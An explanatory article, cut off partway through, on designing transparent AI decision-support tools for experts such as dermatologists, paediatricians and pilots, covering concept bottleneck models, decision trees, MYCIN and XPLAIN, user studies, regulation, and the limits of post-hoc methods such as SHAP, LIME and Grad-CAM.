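# Building transparency into AI decision-support tools for expert users

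## What it means to build transparency in

Doctors, pilots and other professionals increasingly use decision aids, which are software tools that have learned from data to provide a prediction, a recommendation or a piece of evidence. The expert makes the decision. These experts usually have no training in machine learning. Many of the most accurate models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and no one can tell from those numbers why one patient's scan produced a warning and another's did not. Designers have addressed this problem in two ways. Some train the opaque model first and then apply a separate method to explain what it did. Others use built-in transparency, which means that the parts of the tool a user sees are the parts that compute the answer. Papers also call such models "inherently interpretable" or "ante-hoc".

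A dermatologist must decide whether a dark mole is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. She photographs it through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. In the opaque version of the aid, a neural network uses the photograph to estimate the probability of melanoma, say 0.8. A second program then produces a saliency map, a heat map of the image regions it estimates influenced the score. This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. If the map glows along the upper edge of the mole, the dermatologist cannot tell whether the network responded to streaks there, a hair or the shadow of a ruler. She also has no assurance that the glowing region affected the score. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computed, and a separate method does not guarantee it. Even so, most published work on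 explaining skin-cancer models relies on saliency maps, according to a systematic review cited in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2026).

In the transparent version, the tool works through the seven-point checklist that dermatologists already use for melanoma. One part of the model estimates seven findings from the photograph: pigment network, streaks, pigmentation, regression structures, dots and globules, a blue-whitish veil and the pattern of blood vessels. Another part computes the probability of melanoma from those seven values alone. Each finding is a concept, a named property that a person can recognise, and a model with this layout is called a concept bottleneck model. If the tool reports a veil where the dermatologist sees none, she can correct the entry and the tool recalculates the probability. The tool is transparent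 only from the findings onward, because an opaque network still derives them from the pixels.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of design methods, defines a model as transparent by design if its readable components are part of the computation, so that changing them directly alters the output. The heat map fails this test because deleting it leaves the score at 0.8, while the entry for the veil passes because changing it can change the score.

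### Three conditions

Passing that test is not enough to make a model understandable. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets out three further requirements. It assumes a user with a fixed vocabulary, some way of judging whether each word applies to a case, and limited time and mental capacity.

The model and the user must agree on what each concept means, a requirement called concept alignment. For example, any change to an object that makes the user judge it rounder must also raise the model's value for "round". The requirement doesn't limit how much the value rises, since that depends on the units.

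A model's output must depend only on the values of its concepts. For example, if a model classifies an object as an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture should not change the classification. Formally, f(z) = F(c₁(z), …, cₗ(z)), where z is the input, f(z) is the output, c₁(z), …, cₗ(z) are the values of the concepts, and F is some function.

Finally, F must be a function that the user can reason about. No human can process a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and", even though its meaning is definite. Which functions qualify depends on the user. Someone at ease with weighted sums might accept any linear function, where adding one unit of a concept always changes the output by the same amount. Barbiero and colleagues express this as a test in which the average of the function's values at equal distances δ on either side of a point must equal its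 value at the point. A straight line passes, but the square of c fails because the average is c² + δ² instead of c².

A model can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third. For example, a simplified lesion tool might use the rule "refer the patient if there is a veil and the streaks are irregular".

- Suppose the veil detector has in fact learned to respond to the blue ink with which surgeons mark skin. The rule is short and nothing else enters the calculation, but "veil" no longer means what the dermatologist takes it to mean.
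- Suppose instead that both detectors match her judgement, and that the score also picks up the colour cast of one clinic's camera. Two lesions with identical findings now receive different answers, and the screen offers no reason.
- Or suppose that the detectors are sound and no outside signal intrudes, but the tool uses all seven findings, each with three possible values, and looks up the probability in a table. The table has 3⁷, or 2,187, rows. Every row is open to inspection, and nobody could say in general how the tool decides.

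Barbiero and colleagues found each kind of failure in existing systems. They made copies of a handwritten digit with steadily more red in them and tested whether three vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together, ranked the copies correctly. All three departed markedly from the true order, and two could give a different ranking when the same pair of images swapped places. Developers often use such models to label concepts cheaply, so the error can pass into a tool that looks transparent. In the one model they tried to fix, matching each picture to the nearest of a set of reference images sorted by redness recovered the order perfectly. When they had a language model write out its reasoning next to its answer, the answer depended very little on the written text. In a language model built around some 33,000 named concepts, predictions depended almost entirely on about 500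 of them, a great improvement but still far too many for a person to check. Cutting the number to 16 made the predictions worse.

Requiring that concepts fix the output limits how accurate a model can be, as the skin-lesion case shows. The findings contain at most as much information about the diagnosis as the photograph does. Nápoles and colleagues measured the resulting limit on Derm7pt, a public collection of 1,011 images with expert labels for the seven findings. The images fall into 305 distinct profiles of findings, and 50 of those profiles, covering 306 images, include both melanomas and other lesions. For example, one melanoma and one seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, share a profile in which every finding is absent apart from hairpin-shaped vessels. A model that uses only the labelled findings must give both the same answer, so it gets one wrong. The most accurate such model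 gives the majority answer within each profile and is correct on 931 of the 1,011 images, or 92.1%. If a tool that supposedly uses only the checklist does better than this on the full collection, information beyond the labelled findings is affecting its answers. Researchers call this leakage when the extra information is carried in a concept's own value.

The ceiling is fairly high, but a dermatologist should worry more about where the conflicts lie. More than half of the melanomas (136 of 252) share their profiles with other lesions. The checklist separates cases least well where a mistake would do the most harm, and training cannot fix that unless the seven findings change.

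### Where the line blurs

Letting some information bypass the concepts is one way around the ceiling. Barbiero and colleagues add a supplement, r, which draws on the whole input, so that the output becomes F(c(z)) + r(z). They train F separately to keep r from distorting it, and anyone can switch r off to recover the readable model. Small language models of this design matched an opaque model of similar size, and they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. An expert user still loses some transparency when r is on, because two lesions with the same displayed findings can again receive different scores, and the findings account for only part of each score. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability* classes such hybrids as transparent designs but acknowledges that they trade some structural fidelity for capability.

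The boundary is also unclear for the decision tree, the model that textbooks most often present as readable. A tree is a series of questions about a case, in which each answer determines the next question, until a leaf gives the prediction. A doctor can read all of a tree with four questions, but a tree with four thousand leaves explains nothing, even though every part of it is visible. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that someone has to process such a tree before it is useful, for instance by extracting a few short rules, or by comparing two neighbouring leaves to find a small change that would have altered the prediction. This happens after training, often with a separate algorithm, so it is post-hoc by the usual definition.

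They resolve this by asking where the explanation's information comes from. If an algorithm takes a rule directly from the tree, using the tree's own inputs, the rule is true of the tree no matter how late the algorithm extracts it. An explanation from a second model, built to imitate the first, is not guaranteed to be true of the first. This distinction seems more useful to a designer because it allows summaries and simplified displays that are still faithful to the model.

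Decision trees have another problem besides their size. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of two measurements, x and y, where the correct answer depends on whether y is greater than x. A clinician would express this in one sentence ("is it taller than it is wide?"). A standard tree tests one measurement at a time against a fixed threshold, so it has to approximate the diagonal line y = x with a staircase of if-then rules. Those rules are about as informative to a person as the weights of a neural network.

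Even a short path can mislead. Consider a tree that recommends referral if a lesion has either a veil or irregular streaks. It checks for the veil first, and for streaks only if there is no veil. For a lesion with streaks alone, the path reads "no veil, irregular streaks, therefore refer", which wrongly suggests that the absence of a veil counted towards referral, when the streaks alone were enough. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the explanation it needs to contain. They found unnecessary conditions almost everywhere they looked, including in textbook examples and in other researchers' trees that had been optimised to be as small as possible. In medicine, they warn, these conditions may draw a physician's attention away from the symptoms that matter. Their algorithms remove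 the unnecessary conditions in negligible time, but this again means computing an explanation for a model that was supposed to serve as its own explanation.

*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes that other readable models also become harder to follow as they grow, including rule lists and additive models, whose output is a sum of separate contributions that a user can plot one by one. Researchers also disagree about terms. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, others reverse the order, and others use the two words interchangeably. Zhong holds that whether a recipient understands a display is an empirical question, which making the model's information visible does not settle. Built-in transparency means that the explanation comes from the model itself, but designers still have to find out whether a particular doctor can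 use it.

### MYCIN and XPLAIN

Researchers have long known that users can see a rule without understanding it. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred if-then rules, which they had written with physicians. A physician could type WHY to see the reason for one of the program's questions. In one consultation the question was whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. The first WHY brought up a rule connecting this to suppression of the immune system. The second brought up a rule connecting immune suppression to steroid treatment, and the third a rule by which steroids, in a patient with bacterial meningitis, point to *E. coli* and two other bacteria. The rules shown were short, used physicians' terms, and were the ones the program was actually running.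 MYCIN came close to meeting all three conditions that Barbiero and colleagues later set.

William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, tried to turn the rules into teaching material for medical students and found that they were not enough. His standard example, in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982), is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The program did not include the reason for the rule, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could display its steps but could not justify them. It also could not explain the order of its questions, which sometimes reflected a physician's strategy and sometimes only the numbering of the rules. Clancey observed that experts break rules in unusual cases because they can reason about why the rules exist. Without knowing that the danger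 is stained teeth, a physician can only obey the rule or ignore it, and cannot weigh that danger against a life-threatening infection.

William Swartout (1983) argues in *XPLAIN* that justifying a program requires the knowledge its programmers used to write it. He says they normally leave this knowledge out because the program runs without it, much as a cook can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His test case was a program that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. The old version explained its treatment of patients with high blood calcium by reporting that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75.

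Swartout had a second program write a new version of the adviser from two stores of knowledge, rather than writing better explanations for the old one. One store held medical facts, such as that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. The other held principles of treatment, such as reducing the dose of a drug when the patient has a condition that adds to its dangers. The program-writer broke the goal "administer digitalis" into smaller and smaller steps and recorded how each step followed from the facts and principles. When a physician asked why the adviser needed the calcium level, XPLAIN could use that record to give the medical reason.

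The exercise also exposed a mistake in the old adviser, which treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as something that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema did not fit the principle for such conditions, and when Swartout rechecked the medical literature, he found that it slows the removal of the drug from the body, which requires a different correction. He also considered recovering the reasons by analysing a finished program. He argued that recording them during construction is easier, because an analyst would need the same facts and principles and would have to work backwards through steps that might have more than one explanation. His evidence is a set of rebuilt portions of one program, with explanations that readers can compare side by side. He did not measure whether physicians prescribed any better. The argument applies only partly to models that learn from data, because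 nobody had a reason for each number in a neural network. Designers of such models can still record why they chose the model's concepts and what each label is supposed to cover.

Ten years later, Clancey had come to think that even a full set of reasons would not be enough. In Clancey (1993), *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he describes "glass box design" as a relation between a design and the practices of the community that uses it, not a property of the system alone. He writes that if he could have started again in 1975, he would have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to defeat it by bringing new cases from the clinic and explaining why the program failed on them.

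## Finding out what the expert needs to see

Clancey wanted medical students to show him where MYCIN failed. Designers can learn much about where a tool might fail before they build it, by studying the decisions it will support. Learning this early matters more for built-in transparency than for post-hoc explanation, because a team with an opaque model can add another explanation later, but a team whose display is part of the computation has to know what belongs on it before training the model.

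The study starts with a list of decisions, which are narrower than a job or a disease. For example, a Dutch paediatrician who suspects attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) doesn't make the final diagnosis. She decides whether to refer the child to a specialist. For each decision, the designer asks:

- What does the expert already know at this point?
- What further information would change the decision?
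- How much time does the expert have?

The answers determine what the tool must show and when. If a teacher's questionnaire could reverse the referral, the screen must show whether the tool had that questionnaire. If the paediatrician has just read the child's file, a summary of it wastes her time.

### Asking six paediatricians

People are better at saying what they need to see in a particular case than in general. Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, based a method on this at the Dutch research organisation TNO and Delft University of Technology, and tried it on a decision aid for child health. They first used the medical literature to list 20 items that an explanation of a diagnosis might contain, such as the evidence against it or a comparison with similar patients. They then worked with an experienced paediatrician to invent a patient, a seven-year-old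 called Miriam. Her file contained notes of a conversation with her and her mother, and three questionnaires completed by the mother and a teacher. It pointed to ADHD but left some doubt.

In the first of two studies, six paediatricians read the file, made a diagnosis and rated how important each item would be when they explained it to a colleague or to Miriam's mother. They then imagined a tool that suggested either ADHD or no abnormality, and rated what they would want to ask it. All six considered seven items important whether or not the tool's diagnosis matched their own: the information the tool had used, the evidence for its diagnosis, the evidence against, other possible diagnoses, its certainty, what would make it more certain, and its performance on similar cases. Some saw little need to mention contrary evidence when explaining their own diagnoses, but they all wanted it from the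 tool.

The ratings were less useful for deciding what to leave out, because every item got the top mark from at least one paediatrician. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues warn that too much detail can encourage over-reliance. The paediatricians also expected to need less information as they gained experience. They thought certainty and the evidence on both sides would stay important, while the list of inputs and the diagnoses of similar patients would matter less. A specification can reflect this by keeping some items on the main screen and letting the user open the others.

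For the second study, the team turned the items into 12 interface patterns. Each had a need, a sample screen and, where the design choice was not obvious, a reason for it. The team first expressed certainty as the probability that the diagnosis was correct. While drafting the screens, they found that users could mistake 50% for a random guess, or assume that anything lower meant another diagnosis was more likely, so they replaced the percentage with a five-step scale in words. The same six paediatricians then judged the screens in a printed booklet. The only screen that all six expected to improve their decisions compared Miriam with other patients. They rated a table of the tool's past successes and errors as the best guide to its accuracy, although one of them could not understand it.

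No one used a working tool in either study, and the screens showed post-hoc explanations. Favourable ratings also don't show that anyone would make better referrals. The list of needs can still guide the choice of a transparent model. An additive model may suit experts who want evidence on both sides, and a model that compares each case with stored examples, called prototypes, may suit those who want to see similar patients.

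### Equations or advice

Interview studies disagree about how much of a model's workings experts want to see. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) draws on interviews that Tonekaboni and colleagues held with clinicians. One intensive-care clinician "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". A junior clinician said they would give a bare number less weight in a decision than one they fully understood. Intensive-care clinicians also wanted to see what change in the patient had led to a prediction, and regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation.

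Mingels and Penders (2026) came to a different conclusion when they reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians were less interested in technical transparency than in how to use an output and act on it within their existing work. The AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. People who build a tool and also decide what it displays may therefore choose the information they would want themselves.

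Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, consider a tool that recommends a change of dose and explains it with a score for each input, such as +0.12 for age and +0.15 for kidney function. In their view, a practitioner needs to know why the change makes clinical sense for this patient, which the scores do not show. They propose "Explanatory AI", in which a language model gives reasons in the terms of the user's profession. They developed the proposal by drawing on theories of explanation, interviewing and observing six nursing staff in German home care, and interviewing six AI experts.

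This creates a difficulty for built-in transparency, because a language model can write a sound medical reason for lowering a dose even if that reason played no part in the recommendation. Meske and colleagues themselves ask how to keep such explanations faithful. Swartout avoided the problem in XPLAIN by using the medical reasons to construct the program.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 17 of 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the figures on the screen included, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach or whether the remaining fuel included the final reserve. Only four asked how the tool weighted its criteria, and three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. The intensive-care clinician's request for an equation may partly reflect the same concern, since an equation also shows what went into a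 score. A designer can address that concern with precise labels before deciding whether to show any weights. These samples are too small to show what a whole profession wants, and Mingels and Penders found that needs varied with the clinician's role and setting.

### Supporting the steps before the decision

All of these requests assume that the tool gives an answer and must then explain it. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, questions that assumption. A tool that starts with its answer gives the expert a second task, which is to reason backwards from the answer to the facts to check it. Zhang also reports an experiment in which 47 lay people identified professions from short biographies with a tool's help. Their over-reliance on the tool rose over the 50 cases, even among those who did them in ten short sessions.

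Zhang studied the alternative with airline pilots deciding on a diversion, a landing at an airport other than the planned one. Many airlines teach pilots to go through the facts, the options, and the risks and benefits before they decide, and a recommendation skips these steps. In early interviews, four pilots worried more that an AI tool would fail in unusual situations than that they couldn't see inside it. Eight others then discussed two prototypes, one that ranked airports and one that only pointed out possible problems at each. These pilots said they prepare for a diversion throughout a normal flight and always keep a plan B. They would not trust a tool blindly, but they did not want to check every recommendation either.

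Zhang and colleagues then compared four versions of a diversion aid in a flight simulator, with eight professional pilots using each. The plain version was a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and other data, available once an emergency had begun. The second version ranked the airports and recommended up to three. The third gave no recommendations but highlighted possible problems in yellow and red, starting during normal flight. The fourth combined highlights in normal flight with recommendations in an emergency.

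The critical test was a flight to Hamburg, where a power cut closed the airport. The tool favoured Hanover, which was close and had good weather, but it did not account for the many other flights that would also divert there. One of the eight pilots with the plain table chose Hanover without considering the traffic. Six did so with recommendations, four with highlights and three with the combination. Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant, and with such small groups its size is very uncertain.

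Highlights alone could also mislead. The tool marked slightly wet runways at Berlin in red, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. Colouring a cell implies a judgement about its contents, so the designer needs to justify the threshold for applying the colour.

The plain table was not the best version in every scenario. After an engine failure, pilots using the three AI versions decided between 85 and 119 seconds sooner on average than with the plain table. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, those with the combination were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Many had already picked Casablanca during normal flight, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. With no time pressure, as in the Hamburg case, the versions did not differ in speed.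 Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the plain table provided.

On the evidence of these scenarios, the specification for a diversion aid might look like this:

| Moment | What the pilots know | What could change the decision | Time | What the tool should show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | Route, weather and a rough plan B | A new problem at an airport in the plan | Ample | Problems at nearby airports, kept up to date |
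| Engine failure | The earlier plan, though the aircraft has since moved | A crosswind that matters more on one engine | Limited | Problems recalculated for one engine and the new position |
| Passenger's heart attack | A plan for landing quickly | Flying time and distance to a hospital | Very little | A quick check of the plan against the nearest alternatives |
| Destination closed | The airline's preferences, if they ask | Other flights heading for the same airport | About an hour | A full comparison, with a notice that it leaves out traffic |

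### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

In 2023, Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposed another way to avoid opening with a verdict, which he called evaluative AI. Such a tool might list diseases A and C as the most likely, without choosing between them. The doctor decides which to investigate, and the tool shows the evidence for and against that disease.

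In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) measure this evidence using the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding x, the weight is log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)], the logarithm of how many times more probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 40% of melanomas have a blue-whitish veil, but only 5% of other lesions do. The ratio is 8, so a veil has a weight of about 2.1. If another finding is half as common in melanomas as in other lesions, its weight is about −0.7. The two weights add up to 1.4, so together the findings multiply the odds of melanoma by four.

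This display can be an example of built-in transparency, where the evidence on the screen is the model's actual calculation. If the findings are independent of one another both among melanomas and among other lesions, the model's final log odds of melanoma are the initial log odds plus the weights of the findings. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) combines the same measure with concepts found in images and demonstrates a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses.

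Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 lay people, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction with the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. When the model was wrong, the group that saw no prediction agreed with it in 53% of cases, compared with 74% for the group that did. They also disagreed with it more often when it was right (24% compared with 18%). Their probability estimates were slightly more accurate overall, and they took no longer.

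The benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, far more often than anyone would accept in a medical tool. If participants' rates of rejecting correct and wrong answers stayed the same but the model was right more than about 76% of the time, the extra rejections of correct answers would outnumber the errors avoided. Evidence can also mislead, just as a recommendation can. For one house, all the evidence favoured the wrong price, and every participant followed it.

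A second test of Miller's proposal was unfavourable. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 lay people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Some worked alone, and others were shown a recommendation, evidence, or both. Another group could open the evidence with two buttons, as Miller suggests. This group had the worst average score, although the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. Its members took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people working alone, and only 57 of the 91 opened the evidence on both sides every time.

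The model in this test was only slightly more accurate than the unaided participants, so it could not help them much in any format. Kornowicz also took the evidence from SHAP, a post-hoc method that assigns each input a share of the prediction. Neither experiment involved experts, but Miller intended evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes. Zhang considers it suitable when the main difficulty is comparing several hypotheses, as in many diagnoses. The pilots' main difficulty was gathering the information. Designers should find out which difficulty their users face before adopting either approach.

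### What the law requires users to see

In the United States, software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decision. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

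A tool that fails this test may still reach the market as a regulated device. Passing the test is not enough for an exemption, because the type of data the tool analyses also matters. The dermatologist's aid analyses a photograph, so it falls outside the exemption however readable its model is. A tool that works from symptoms and laboratory results could qualify.

FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding but sets out how the agency interprets the law. It dates from 29 January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that it replaced a version issued on 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 guidance. Under the guidance, software should give professionals enough information about the basis of a recommendation that they can avoid relying primarily on the recommendation itself. A commentary in the National Law Review adds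 that this information includes relevant facts about the patient and what remains unknown.

Time matters here, as it did for the pilots, because a readable model does not help a clinician who has no time to read it. According to another commentary in the National Law Review, the FDA now considers the urgency of the decision and the degree of automation when it judges whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. FDA (2026) does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that uses blood pressure, smoking history and other data to estimate a patient's general future risk of a heart attack or similar event, but it will continue to oversee an otherwise identical tool that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours.

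Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act sets transparency requirements for the systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that deployers, the organisations or professionals who use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. The article doesn't prescribe a type of model, so it doesn't require built-in transparency.

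As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, postponed it for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duty applies from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the standards that providers will use to comply.

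## Deciding whether explanations added afterwards are enough

Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act requires a particular type of model. A team could therefore train the most accurate network it can, then add post-hoc explanations with software that works on existing models. Whether that is enough depends on what a user can safely conclude from an explanation, which depends on how the software produces it.

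### How the software makes an explanation

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) calculates each input's share of a prediction. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. The software starts from a baseline, adds the patient's findings one at a time and records how much each one changes the model's output. The change can depend on the order in which findings are added, so the software averages over every possible order.

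Suppose that two models estimate the risk of a complication, in per cent, from two findings, A and B:

| Findings present | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| A alone | 10 | 20 |
| B alone | 30 | 40 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

For a patient with both findings, adding A in model 1 leaves the risk at 10 if A comes first and raises it from 30 to 50 if A comes after B, so A adds 10 points on average. B adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after A, so it adds 30 on average. In model 2, A adds 10 points and B adds 30 in either order. SHAP therefore gives the same explanation for both models. In each model, the contributions add up to 40 points, the difference between the baseline and the prediction.

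The models nevertheless disagree about a patient with A alone. Model 1 predicts a risk of 10, the same as for someone with neither finding, and model 2 predicts 20. This matters to a doctor considering a treatment that would remove B, because her patient would then have A alone. She cannot work out the predicted risk after treatment from the two contributions, although both are correct. Each is an average of several comparisons, and different comparisons can have the same average.

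Twenty inputs produce more than a million combinations to compare, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the averages. Most models also cannot run with an input missing. The software fills the gap with values from other cases, so the explanation depends partly on which cases the designer supplies.

LIME, or "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simpler model to the outputs of the model being explained. Da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, applied it to networks that look for breast cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. The software divides an image into segments and makes 10,000 copies with random segments blacked out. It runs the network on every copy and fits a weighted sum of the segments to the results, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. Each segment's coefficient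 in that sum determines its colour on the map.

LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g). Here f is the network, L measures how badly g matches f on copies near the case x, πₓ defines "near", and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The doctor reads g, which only approximates the network that made the prediction. The method works poorly when a tumour fills the whole image. Hiding one segment then barely changes the prediction because the others still show cancer, so every segment gets a low score even though the evidence is plentiful.

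Grad-CAM, a common way of making saliency maps, uses values from the network's last image-processing layer. This layer holds a stack of coarse grids, each with high values where the network has detected some pattern. For each grid, the software calculates how much the diagnosis's score would change, on average, if one of the grid's values rose slightly. It multiplies each grid by this average, adds the grids together, sets any negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. Setting negative totals to zero removes the regions that counted against the diagnosis, but all six Dutch paediatricians wanted a tool to show contrary evidence.

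A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would change the model's answer. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, produced such explanations for a network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Their software takes replacement values from a sample of 100 other patients and looks for the smallest set of measurements whose replacement would take the patient out of the top 5% of risk. In their example, the changes were a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less supplementary oxygen.

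This explanation is true of the model, because the software ran the altered case and the answer changed. But it describes only one of many possible changes, and it is not medical advice, since turning down the oxygen would lower the score but could harm the patient. The network has presumably learned that sicker patients receive more oxygen.

### Rudin's objection

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which urges designers to use interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones afterwards. Her central argument is that unless an explanation matches the model completely, it is sometimes wrong, and the user has no way of knowing when. If it did match completely, it could replace the model, and "one would not need the original model in the first place".

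*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) used AraucanaXAI, which grows a small decision tree around each patient to explain an opaque model's prediction. The trees gave the same answer as the model for 48 of 50 patients. For the other two, a clinician would have read orderly reasoning towards the opposite conclusion from the model's. Even in the 48 matching cases, the trees may have reached the model's answer by a different route.

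Rudin also objects that an explanation may leave out too much to be useful. In her view, a saliency map shows only which parts of an image affect a network's output. If the map highlights the edge of a mole, a dermatologist can't tell from it how the network used that edge to reach a diagnosis.

Her third claim is that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* calls the belief in their superiority a myth. It adds that this belief, together with existing investment and the difficulty of building interpretable models, encourages companies to market post-hoc explanations as a substitute. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports a counterargument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.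 The two positions conflict only where an opaque model is more accurate, which designers have to establish for each task.

The dilemma applies most strongly to methods such as LIME that show the user a second model, and less strongly to counterfactuals. An explanation of one prediction can be true without reproducing the whole model, just as a rule that an algorithm extracts from a decision tree is true of that tree. The technical evidence therefore has to be assessed separately for each method.

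### Maps that look right

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the trained weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Some methods produced much the same map as before, because they mostly traced the outlines of objects in the picture. Grad-CAM was among those that passed. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, acknowledge the finding that such methods can produce reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

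Passing this test is a minimum requirement. It shows that a map depends on the network's training, but not that the bright regions affected the network's decision. The test also shows that a plausible appearance is poor evidence for a map, yet developers still rely on it. In *ViTCNN*, which describes a network for diagnosing breast and cervical disease, an expert looked at some of the heat maps and confirmed that they matched known signs of disease. The paper concludes that the network bases its decisions on clinically meaningful regions, but the expert could confirm only that the regions were medically relevant, not that the network used them. *Explainable ensemble deep learning with semantic searching for skin disease classification* also judges its maps by eye, explaining that its images came without outlines of the lesions. Outlines would have allowed a more exact comparison, but only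 with a dermatologist's view of the lesion, which would still not show what the network used.

Da Silva measured the two properties separately on three networks. To compare the maps with experts' judgement, he calculated how much each map overlapped with the area pathologists had outlined as tumour in 2,847 small images. To measure faithfulness, he removed each map's highest-ranked pixels a few at a time and recorded how far the network's estimated probability of cancer fell. The probability should fall quickly if the network relies on those pixels.

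Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, overlapped most with the pathologists' outlines, but SHAP was the most faithful. In the best network, the Grad-CAM++ map and the outline shared 52% of their combined area, compared with 46% for SHAP, though this difference was not statistically significant. Faithfulness, measured by the average fall in probability, was 0.61 for SHAP, 0.57 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.44 for the original Grad-CAM. A designer who picks the map that pathologists find most natural may therefore give up some faithfulness.

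The methods also disagreed with one another. Pairs of methods scored between 0.52 and 0.71 on a scale where 0 means that their maps share no highlighted areas and 1 means that they highlight identical areas. A pathologist who sees only one map cannot tell that another method would have highlighted different tissue. Da Silva suggests marking a region as reliable if at least two of the three most similar methods highlight it. This would remove some quirks of individual methods, but not errors they share, such as a tendency to follow outlines.

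The comparison with pathologists covered only tumour images that the networks had classified correctly, so it does not show how the maps look when a network is wrong, which is when a pathologist most needs help. No pathologist used the maps to make a diagnosis. Da Silva himself considers a study with pathologists essential before anyone claims the maps are ready for use.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

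Users often assume that raising an input with a large positive SHAP value would raise the output, and that changing an input with a SHAP value of zero would make no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that neither conclusion follows. It cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

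Their proof concerns attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction for a set of baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the contribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from a baseline to the case.

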